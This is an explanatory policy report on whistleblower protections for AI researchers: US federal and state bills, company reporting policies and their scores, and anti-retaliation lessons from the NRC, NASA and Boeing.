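Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The limit would cover state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not general laws or rules about how people use AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, which quotes the draft.

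Commentators disagree about whether this would override SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that it could override all three state frontier laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Trahan's office said the laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Because Trahan sponsored the draft, her office's statement is the best guide to what it was meant to do.

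The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills to get it through the House's committees. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws the bill is meant to override. None of the nine sections in the summary is about whistleblowers. Congress could therefore replace the state safety laws without passing any federal protection for people who report violations.

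SB 53's ban on retaliation might still survive. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties, and a ban on punishing employees isn't clearly any of these. But researchers would lose the easier way to qualify for protection, which is to report that the company broke its duties under SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Breaking a framework would then violate federal law. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a federal violation, not just safety staff, so it might cover researchers who report broken frameworks. If Congress also passed S. 1792, researchers in every state would have similar protection.

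Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one.

### Amendments that AIWI and CARMA propose

Gitau and colleagues analysed S. 1792 for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research organisation. They support the bill but want to change much of it. Their proposal to delete "failure to appropriately respond" would probably be the most useful to the researcher with the shortened test, because reporting a substantial and specific danger would then be enough for protection. They would also protect reports of violations of state AI laws, and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. A researcher who refused to record an unfinished test as complete could then be protected without having reported anything, if the false record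 would break a law.

Other amendments would cover people the company doesn't pay. An outside evaluator who tests a model before release may see that the company has published only the flattering results. But S. 1792 covers only people who work for the company for pay, and many evaluators have an unpaid partnership with it. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point out that Congress had to widen Sarbanes-Oxley for a similar reason. The Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company.

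Companies sometimes have a good reason to cut off an evaluator, such as a breach of security rules. Sayidali and colleagues accept this, but worry that a company could use the same rules against someone who has found an inconvenient problem.

Gitau and colleagues want workers on visas to get permission to stay and work in the US for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. A worker wouldn't have to win the case first, but the Department of Homeland Security would have to find the claim of retaliation credible, so workers couldn't be sure of getting it.

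The proposed amendments would also add California's presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a report and count equity when calculating double back pay. Another amendment would let authorities seek a court order as soon as they find reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. This might add less than it appears to, because the aviation procedure already allows early reinstatement, but a court order could also stop a threatened dismissal.

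Under the proposed penalties, a company could pay up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue per violation, which would be $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Individuals who deliberately retaliate could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the report concerned a substantial danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues expect the penalties to work mainly as a deterrent, with few prosecutions. But Sarnoff and Sayed's model of how managers adapt suggests that managers who fear prison might avoid working with anyone likely to report them.

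### SEC Rule 21F-17 as a model

S. 1792 would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but it wouldn't forbid the company from writing an unlawfully broad agreement. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, which found that such agreements discourage people from reporting even when no court would enforce them.

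The SEC's Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on in 2024, bans impeding reports to the agency. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of its contracts without finding an employee the contracts silenced. It brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

Gitau and colleagues want similar wording in S. 1792. This seems to be one of their strongest proposals, because it would help people who are still deciding whether to report, and companies could comply cheaply by adding a clear exception to their contracts. But some companies have kept writing agreements that the SEC's rule prohibits, so a ban would need an agency willing to check them.

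### Public disclosure

Gitau and colleagues would also protect disclosures to the press or the public if the researcher has already reported the problem and no adequate action followed, or if the researcher reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger or that official channels would be futile.

US government employees already have a limited right to go directly to the public, although such a right has been described as unprecedented in the country. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was endangering people in national parks and on a parkway. The government dismissed her, and the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement in 2011.

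Extending this to AI companies would be a bigger step, since they hold secrets that a competitor or hostile government could use. The futility condition may be too generous, because many employees at any company think reporting is futile. Congress could reasonably drop it and accept the other two.

### Financial rewards

S. 1792 contains no rewards for whistleblowers. Beri and Baker argue that a future AI whistleblower office should pay people 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The SEC pays the same share when penalties exceed $1 million.

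A reward makes a successful report worth more to the researcher. In the earlier example of futility, the researcher saw a 4% chance of success and an expected cost of 23 days' pay. Success would have to be worth more than 575 days' pay to make the report worthwhile, but finishing the test was worth only 100 days' pay. A large reward could cover the difference, which protection against retaliation alone could not.

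SB 53, though, caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the researcher would get at most $300,000 for each one, much less than the $1.5 million average stock-based pay at OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 100 days could bring a fine of up to $100 million and a reward of $10 million to $30 million.

If the three-day test was legal, there is no penalty and so no reward. Similarly, the National Whistleblower Center says S. 1792 leaves out rewards because Congress usually offers them only after setting standards for an industry, which it hasn't done for AI. Rewards also don't help a researcher who wants the company to fix a problem quietly, and they might tempt someone to let a violation grow before reporting it.

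Some AI workers may already qualify for rewards under the False Claims Act. Legal 500 explains that the act lets a person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. If a company won a federal contract by falsely claiming it had finished the hacking test, the researcher might be able to sue under the act.

### Objections about false reports, secrets and vagueness

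Employers worry that workers will use S. 1792 to turn ordinary disagreements into legal claims. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warns in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) of complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". The bill would apply to any employer whose workers report AI problems, so a hospital or a bank could face such a complaint, not just OpenAI.

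The law does not protect deliberate lies, because a worker must reasonably believe what they report. The aviation procedure also lets the Labor Department make a worker pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint, according to the text on Justia, a legal website. That is very little compared with a frontier researcher's pay. A much larger penalty would discourage liars more, but it would also discourage honest people who fear that a court might not believe them.

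The worry about vagueness is more serious, although courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades. In Chambers's case, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Chambers could cite accidents on a particular road with too few officers. The researcher with the shortened test could point to rising scores and a release date, but might know only roughly how likely an attack was. A court could easily reject the claim if the researcher wrote only that the test felt rushed.

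S. 1792 puts trade secrets at less risk because it covers only reports made inside the company or to public authorities. Federal law already gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", so a company might argue that a researcher who copied test logs onto a personal computer had lost protection. The researcher would be safer describing the logs and letting investigators request them.

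### Lukewarm references and lost projects

The law on retaliation covers more than dismissal. Sheila White, a railway forklift operator, was moved to harder and dirtier track work after she complained of sex discrimination, though her job classification and pay stayed the same. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour, ruling that an action counts as retaliation under discrimination law if it might well dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining.

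Losing an important research project could meet the same test, because it might well stop a reasonable researcher from reporting. But S. 1792 refers to discrimination in the "terms and conditions" of work, and a court might decide that a change of project within the same job doesn't qualify. The EU directive is clearer, because it lists transfers of duties, negative performance assessments and withheld promotions among the forms of prohibited retaliation.

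Even if the researcher won a case over a lost project, they might collect little. If their salary stayed the same, they lost no pay, so an award of double back pay would be zero. They could still ask for damages or for the project back, but the company would probably have released the model by the time a court decided.

Workers also have some protection against retaliatory references. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that a former Shell employee could sue over a bad reference that he said was punishment for a discrimination complaint. The EU directive prohibits negative references as retaliation and industry-wide blacklisting. S. 1792 would prohibit blacklisting and discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which probably includes references. California law already makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to keep a former employee from getting a job, and the employee can sue for three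 times the damages.

A former manager can give a lukewarm reference without misrepresenting anything, for example by saying the researcher was "fine" and changing the subject. To win a retaliation case, the researcher would have to find out about the conversation, show that the manager would have been warmer if the researcher hadn't reported a safety concern, and usually persuade someone at the new company to testify. That person has little reason to get involved in another company's dispute.

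The former manager may also have moved to a rival company by then. Most of these laws restrict the employer and people acting for it, so they may not cover a private remark by someone who no longer works there.

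## Company reporting policies and independent channels

A company's own reporting channel can be much faster than a court. It could get the hacking test restarted while the researcher still has a job, but only if the manager can't block the report or easily work out who made it.

### Getting a report past a hostile manager

A researcher who wants to report the three-day test without the manager's knowledge needs a channel that accepts anonymous reports and lets investigators send questions back, because a first message usually leaves something out. The person who receives the report should not answer to the manager or to the executive who set the launch date. That person also needs to be able to demand the test logs and get help from someone who can interpret them, since a compliance officer may not know what rising scores on a hacking test mean.

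The researcher then needs a reply. Someone who hears nothing may conclude that the company ignored the report, and may go to a journalist or never report anything again. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, as revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. It sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, and says only that OpenAI will tell people when the review has ended. A report about the short test would probably count as a safety concern, so the launch could easily happen before the researcher hears back.

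Someone also has to check for retaliation later, because a manager can wait until the next performance review to retaliate. OpenAI's staff "may" contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, for certain kinds of complaint such as harassment or retaliation. If an investigation closes in February and the manager gives a bad rating in July, a check in March will miss it. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and in July 2026 it gave all nine AI companies it assessed zero points on this item.

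Long-term monitoring for retaliation is hard to combine with anonymity, because nobody can track the performance ratings of a person they can't identify. Monitoring also can't establish why someone who reported a concern was later rated poorly or made redundant. Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee in Britain, reported a manager whom Google later dismissed for gross misconduct. She said the company then retaliated against her and made her redundant, but an employment tribunal rejected all three of her claims.

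### When only three people saw the test

The details in an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. Suppose a researcher reports that a test was stopped early, and only three people saw this happen. Their manager starts with a one-in-three chance of guessing who reported it. If one of the three had objected in a meeting, and the manager thinks this person is eight times as likely to have made the report as either of the others, the manager would be 80% sure that this person did it. The manager could also be wrong and punish somebody who didn't report anything.

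OpenAI says it cannot get the metadata that would identify someone who uses its anonymous line. This helps if executives try to identify the person, but technical protections can't stop a manager from recognizing the concern from a meeting where that person raised it.

Investigators can make it harder for a manager to guess who reported a concern. They could ask every team for the planned and actual lengths of its last five tests, instead of questioning one team about one test, and the manager might never learn that anyone had complained. This takes time, which the researcher may not have if the launch is next week. The researcher could also leave out details that only one person knew, but OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague.

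Confidential reporting is an alternative in which the investigator knows the reporter's name but keeps it from the manager. In the European Union, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity, or any information from which someone could deduce it, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. This wording suits small teams, where the details of a report can reveal who made it. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises only to limit the information to people who need it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticises this difference because a researcher in San Francisco can't tell whether the European protection applies there.

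Employees may attract their managers' attention just by learning how to report a concern. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the web page of a campaign for open reporting policies, cites a former insider who said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. A company could fix this by requiring everyone to take the training.

### What five companies promise

OpenAI publishes its whole reporting policy, and Anthropic publishes the part that deals with breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Google, Meta and xAI keep their full policies private but have described them in surveys. The answers for Google and xAI below come from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Google reported no changes in 2026, and xAI did not answer that year. Outsiders can't check these answers against the policies.

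| Company | Who receives reports | What staff can report | Do breaches of the safety framework count? | Reports about a senior leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Manager, compliance, HR, legal, security, anonymous line | Misconduct and safety concerns | Yes, as a safety concern, or as misconduct if intentional | Investigators check for conflicts of interest and may tell the board's audit committee |
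| Anthropic (public part) | Several recipients, including an executive independent of the Responsible Scaling Officer | Breaches of the safety framework | Yes | A board member must be one recipient if the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR, an outside party | Lawbreaking, safety concerns, pressure to stay silent, misleading outsiders | Yes | Investigators don't need management's approval |
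| Meta (planned AI channel) | Governance staff, Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk | Breaches of the safety framework, catastrophic dangers | Yes | No separate channel known |
| xAI | Manager, HR, legal | Lawbreaking | Only if they break the law | Investigators don't need management's approval |

All five companies also say staff can go to public authorities. xAI's policy would cover an honestly run three-day test only if the test broke a law. Google and OpenAI accept safety concerns about lawful conduct. The public part of Anthropic's policy covers the test only if stopping early breached the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, though the company says a private policy covers violations of law, company policies and its own standards.

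Anthropic's policy has changed quickly. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports at first went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they were about that officer. The person in charge of carrying out the safety policy therefore usually received complaints about breaches of it. In 2026 Anthropic added recipients and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. An informal question could suit a researcher who isn't sure that three days was too short and doesn't want to accuse anyone.

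Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing its AI channel. All reports, including anonymous ones, would ultimately go to the three recipients in the table. A report that the Chief AI Officer had ordered an end to the test would therefore reach that same officer, unless Meta adds an exception.

OpenAI's process for reporting senior leaders is less clear than its survey answers suggest. OpenAI told the institute that people can report to a board member or a board committee, but its policy doesn't list either as a recipient of misconduct reports. A junior researcher who reads only the policy wouldn't know that a board member would accept the report. AIWI also found no separate process for reports about senior leaders and no right to appeal to the board's safety committee.

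Company reporting policies may be hard to enforce. AIWI points out that an internal policy doesn't create legal rights unless it explicitly does so, and that US technology companies' employment contracts usually let them dismiss people at will. OpenAI bans retaliation for any safety concern raised in good faith, which covers much more than California law does. But if a manager retaliated against a researcher for raising a concern about a lawful test, the researcher might have no legal claim. OpenAI could still discipline the manager, since its penalties for retaliation include dismissal.

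### Whether company lawyers should receive complaints

The National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, advises people to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by the legal department. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest, don't have to pass a complaint on to the government, and may later defend the company against the employee who made it. AIWI also warns that OpenAI hasn't ruled out invoking attorney-client privilege, which can keep conversations with lawyers out of court. A researcher who sues might then be unable to see what the company's lawyers said about the report.

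This objection is strong, but it applies to some reports more than others. A company often wants to know about a problem. If the executives believe the test ran for ten days, a lawyer who finds out otherwise has good reason to tell them before they repeat the error to a regulator. Lawyers may also stop a manager from punishing the researcher, because retaliation is expensive. The conflict is much worse when the executives themselves cut the test short, since the lawyers might then want as little as possible in writing.

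OpenAI's 2026 revision gives the central role to its compliance team, which partly answers the objection. But compliance officers also work for the company, and AIWI couldn't tell how independent they are of the lawyers and executives. It would probably be better for compliance to report to a board committee, and for lawyers to give advice but not decide which reports go forward. Even then, a researcher with a serious complaint should speak to their own lawyer first, as AIWI recommends.

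### Scoring the policies

The Future of Life Institute rates each company's policy on 29 items, from anonymous reporting to the independence of investigators, drawing on international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Each item gets 0 to 10 points, or 0 if there is no information. The institute groups the items into five categories, and the overall score seems to be the average of the five category scores.

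The Future of Life Institute (2025) first published such scores in July 2025, when it rated an international standard for whistleblowing systems at 8.35 for comparison. The November scores come from its second round (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
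| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Some of the rise reflects real changes, such as OpenAI's longer policy and Anthropic's decision to publish. But Google's score more than tripled in four months without a published policy, probably because the institute had more information to score.

The small differences between the top three scores mean little. In July 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy clearly offers it and the institute had given the company 10 for it in November 2025. Correcting that item would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to about 5.6, the same as Google's. The institute also gave Anthropic zero for a separate channel for reports about executives, although Anthropic has one for reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

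Companies can also describe their own policies generously. In answer to a question that mentioned journalists, OpenAI told the institute that its policy broadly protects people who report concerns outside the company, but it added a note that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure.

A company can have a decent reporting policy and still treat its critics harshly. Meta more than doubled its score between November 2025 and July 2026. Over a similar period, it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a memoir critical of the company. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute concluded that such conduct undermined Meta's reasonable scores. Although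 the memoir isn't a safety report, Meta's staff could reasonably wonder how the company would treat someone who made one.

### xAI's written commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. One researcher scored each part first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

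xAI scored 50% on risk culture, which covers the tone set by leaders, staff awareness of risk and whether people can speak up. Anthropic scored the same, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. Anyone who saw only this result might conclude that xAI was one of the better places to raise a concern. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave xAI's reporting policy 1 out of 10, partly because xAI said it set no deadlines and did not explicitly ban any of the forms of retaliation listed in the survey.

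Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns the month after it released the final version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the written text, so they would have given xAI the same score whether or not this unproven allegation is true. They acknowledge that companies may not follow their written commitments, and cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without the safety documentation it had committed to publish.

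Written policies are still useful because staff can hold a company to a specific promise more easily than to a vague one, and because California can fine a company for breaking its own framework. A high score is evidence of what a company has promised, but very weak evidence of how its managers behave.

### Advice and money from outside

A researcher who doubts their own judgement may want an expert's opinion before accusing anyone. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The researcher might ask whether three days is normally enough for a hacking test if the scores are still rising. The answer could prevent a mistaken complaint, or make a report more persuasive if the expert shares the concern.

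The service can't replace an investigation, because the experts don't see the logs and can't restart the test. Employees also have to make their questions specific enough to get a useful answer without revealing secrets. When announcing its revised policy, OpenAI (2026) repeated that its confidentiality agreements still cover trade secrets. Its employees may be especially nervous about asking outsiders anything because the company dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

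AIWI also offers defence grants for AI whistleblowers and puts people in touch with lawyers who work for free. This reduces what a researcher would lose from retaliation, especially one who couldn't otherwise afford a lawsuit, but it doesn't replace lost equity or a good reference. The help is most useful before the researcher decides whom to report to, because a lawyer can explain which recipients the law covers.

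### The campaign for policies and outcome figures

In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 signatories began asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had already done so in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. AIWI considers Anthropic the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or regulator. AIWI said that one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

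AIWI also wants companies to publish outcomes, such as how many reports they received, how many they upheld and how many of the people who made them had since left. None of the frontier AI companies seems to do this. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies it assessed zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally shared some usage figures with the evaluator METR, but has not released them in regular public reports.

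Outside AI, it is fairly common for companies to publish statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens also publish annual figures, according to the Future of Life Institute.

AI companies reasonably worry that publishing small numbers could identify individual complaints. If a company reported that it had upheld one complaint about a hacking test that year, everyone on the team would know which one. It could avoid this by combining categories or publishing figures for several years together. A low number of reports may mean that staff have few concerns or that they are afraid to raise them, so companies would also need an anonymous staff survey to interpret it. The institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

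### Whether hotlines work

The best evidence that internal reporting helps comes from other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits, even though misconduct leads to both reports and lawsuits. Companies that encourage reporting may be better managed in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The study also provides little evidence about dangers that are legal, such as releasing a model after a three-day test, because they may never lead to a fine.

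AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells reporting software. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. This is weaker evidence, since a company can't count losses it never discovered.

None of these results shows that a hotline protects the person who uses it. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Whether this means internal reporting is riskier depends on what share of all reporters start inside the company. If that share is also 95%, internal reporters face the same risk as others. If it is only 75%, their risk is about six times as high. The 75% figure is available only for people who won SEC awards in 2021, a small and unusually successful group.

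Reporting to a regulator may be somewhat safer than reporting internally, because a manager can't punish a report that nobody at the company knows about. The law can also favour reporting externally. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't cover people who report internally but not to the SEC. A researcher whose complaint involves securities fraud may therefore be safer reporting to both the company and the SEC. The SEC would usually have no role in a complaint about a lawful but dangerous test, and the people who could restart the test work at the company.

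## Ways to stop one manager from deciding a career

A researcher can use a reporting channel to bypass a hostile manager, and may win compensation in court years later. In the meantime, the manager usually still writes the researcher's reviews, assigns their projects and answers reference calls from other employers. A company can also reduce the manager's power by having other people do some of these things, so that the researcher depends less on one person. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight and universities.

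### Promotion by committee

A committee reduces a manager's power over promotions only if its members hear from people other than the manager. At Google, by one account, peers give feedback but the manager summarises it for the committee, so all the members rely on one person's version of it.

A company could somewhat reduce a manager's control over promotions by having colleagues send their comments directly to the promotion committee and by letting researchers apply without a nomination. If the manager says that a researcher slows the team down and four colleagues disagree, the committee at least has a reason to ask what the manager means. But colleagues may blame the researcher for a missed launch, or depend on the same manager. The committee also can't credit a researcher for work on a project that the manager never assigned them.

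The owners of the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2004 that they had created a board of executives to review proposed disciplinary actions, promotions and transfers. The board was supposed to make sure that managers weren't punishing workers for raising safety concerns. An internal NRC study describes the board and is included in the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

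The study doesn't report whether retaliation fell. A board like this can also easily overlook someone whose manager never proposes them for promotion, unless it gets a list of everyone eligible.

### Second supervisors and ratings of managers

A second supervisor who sees the researcher's work can vouch for it, and may notice if the manager stops inviting the researcher to meetings. Many universities give doctoral students two supervisors. A company can get some of the same benefit by having researchers meet regularly with their manager's superior, so that the manager doesn't control everything the superior hears. These meetings need to be routine for everyone, because a manager would notice if only one researcher asked for one.

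This fails if the second supervisor is junior to the first, or if the superior is the executive who wants the model released. In the hacking-test example, a superior who had approved the launch date might be less sympathetic than the manager.

Ratings by staff make managers depend partly on the researchers they manage. In *It's time to put an end to mentee abuse in academia*, Buscemi (2021) proposes making trainees' evaluations of their mentors a standard part of tenure, promotion and salary reviews.

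Buscemi also reports that in 2018 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's biomedical research, began encouraging victims of harassment to complain. The agency received more than 300 complaints. Seventy-five lead researchers lost their funding and 61 left their institutions. Before then, none had lost funding over such misconduct. An outside funder can evidently act against someone a university would rather keep. But these figures don't show what happened to the careers of the people who complained.

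Universities may be reluctant to act on bad ratings. According to *Research misconduct linked to bullying* (2023), a statement by the EMCR Forum, which represents early- and mid-career scientists in Australia, institutions usually push out several junior whistleblowers before they remove a star researcher for bullying. An AI company that badly needs a manager's expertise could easily do the same. On a team of five, the manager might guess who gave a bad rating, and frightened staff might give good ones. Combining ratings over two years would make guessing harder but delay any action.

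### A right to change teams

A researcher who moves to another team at the same company gets a new manager without losing unvested equity or a work visa, as they could by resigning. A right to transfer would be most useful if the old manager couldn't block the move and the company guaranteed a comparable job.

However, a manager may be glad to see a critic leave. In the NRC's surveys of staff who had formally dissented, some believed that the agency had relocated or reassigned them as a result. The researcher should therefore decide whether to move or stay.

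Moving to another team has other drawbacks for the researcher whose test was shortened. They might lose access to the test logs before anyone has checked them, and the company might have only one team that tests hacking ability. The new manager can also ask the old one for an opinion. Where few teams do the same work, it may be better to leave the researcher on the team and have someone else write their performance reviews, though the manager would still control their daily work.

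### References from someone else

When a researcher reports a problem, the company could agree with them on the wording of a reference before the relationship gets worse, or let a senior colleague provide the reference. British employers sometimes agree on a reference when they settle a dispute with a departing employee. These measures help most when only one senior person knows the researcher's work.

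Nobody can do much to police informal references. A company can tell its managers to send all enquiries to the personnel office, but it can't easily enforce this. The EMCR Forum warns that in a country as small as Australia, falling out with a prominent researcher can end a career. The same could happen in frontier AI research, which has more jobs but few employers.

A second supervisor may help a researcher more than any rule about references. If two or three senior people know the researcher's work well, a new employer who hears a lukewarm opinion from one can ask another, though the employer may not bother to.

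### How the NRC handles dissent

The NRC has a formal procedure for staff who disagree with one of its technical, legal or policy positions. Under its rules (NRC, 2023), an employee first discusses the disagreement with their supervisor. If that doesn't settle it, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". The programme's manager then works with the employee, the deciding official and the director of the enforcement office to set up a panel of people who know the subject.

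The panel reports to that official, who is normally the head of an office or region, or a deputy. The official gives the employee a decision with reasons, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or its commissioners. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager or the programme's manager to submit the opinion for them. The agency gives employees working time to prepare a case. Employees must carry out the final decision even if they still disagree.

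If an AI company used this procedure, someone other than the person who stopped the hacking test would judge whether three days was enough. The researcher would also have some say over who reviewed the question. But moving the technical decision to someone else doesn't change who writes the researcher's performance review. The NRC makes managers responsible for ensuring that dissent doesn't count against employees in their appraisals. In its 2018 study, the NRC noted that it wasn't clear how offices did this.

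In 2010 the agency's inspector general found several employees whose ratings had fallen right after they formally objected to a document, but could not establish that the objections were the reason.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that three-quarters of dissenters in one survey said they had received poor reviews after objecting. About 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they objected. These percentages probably come from very few people. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) published results the agency had blacked out, which suggest that only nine people who had filed differing professional opinions answered the 2013 survey, and possibly only one answered the 2016 survey.

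Larger surveys are better evidence of what the NRC's staff believed. In 2015, 77% of employees thought it was usually safe to speak up at the agency, compared with 45% in 1998. But about a third thought that using the formal procedures, one of which the agency had run for decades, hurt people's careers, and around half didn't know. Of the roughly 15% who would not use the procedures, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason.

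### Checking pay and ratings after a report

After a researcher reports a safety concern, a company could ask someone outside the team to check the researcher's ratings, bonuses, projects and promotions for a year or two and compare them with those from before the report. A manager would need this reviewer's approval before lowering a rating or taking away a project. This would weaken the manager's control over pay and make minor retaliation easier to spot. One year of checks would cover two ratings at a company that reviews staff twice a year, but a blocked promotion might take longer to show up.

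The NRC considered something similar in 2018. Its study proposed an advisory panel that would look at certain personnel decisions before they took effect, although several members of the group that discussed the idea thought it unnecessary. The study gave two hypothetical examples:

- A supervisor wants to cancel training for an employee who keeps raising a differing view. If the budget really requires it, the panel could support the decision and suggest that the supervisor explain the reason and announce all similar cancellations at once.
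- A supervisor wants to lower an employee's rating for communication because the employee's formal objection was badly written. The panel would ask whether the employee's other writing had also got worse. It might then advise against the lower rating, or recommend justifying it with other examples.

The advice in the second example would teach an honest manager to judge the employee's work as a whole, but it could also teach a vindictive one to leave the objection out of the paperwork. The reviewer should therefore read the manager's first draft as well as the final version, and ask colleagues about the employee's work.

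If the report was anonymous, the company could instead check the whole team's ratings or survey its members about fear of retaliation. When 20% or more of a nuclear plant's employees have said they feared retaliation for raising concerns, the NRC has historically considered whether the plant's management needed to act. The agency estimated that about 20% of its own staff believed speaking up could lead to reprisals.

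### Safety staff outside the product line

A company can also have safety staff answer to someone who isn't responsible for launching the product. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called for NASA's culture to change. Safety had been losing out to cost and schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

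NASA's 2004 plan for returning the shuttle to flight described a new Engineering and Safety Center that did its own testing, analysis and reviews. A similar centre at an AI company could run the remaining seven days of the hacking test even if the original team refused. This would make a report more likely to succeed and the researcher less dependent on the team's manager. However, NASA's plan isn't evidence that engineers who objected went on to have better careers.

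Boeing's experience is more useful on that question. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, inspect aircraft and do other work on its behalf. In 2021, after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing separated the administration of this group from its design engineers and business units. An expert panel that the FAA set up examined the results in 2023 and early 2024, partly through more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff.

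The panel found that people in the group could still suffer, for example through limited career growth, for raising safety concerns or making decisions Boeing didn't like. Some reported that their leaders had started treating them differently or had changed their assignments without being asked. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones in practice. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure.

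Boeing moved these engineers on its organisation chart, but ordinary company supervisors kept control over their pay and career paths and took part in the annual review of their work for the FAA. In an excerpt quoted by The Air Current, the panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation. Retaliation was still possible, though, especially through salaries and the rankings Boeing used for furloughs.

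Executives also had little direct financial reason to put safety first. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022.

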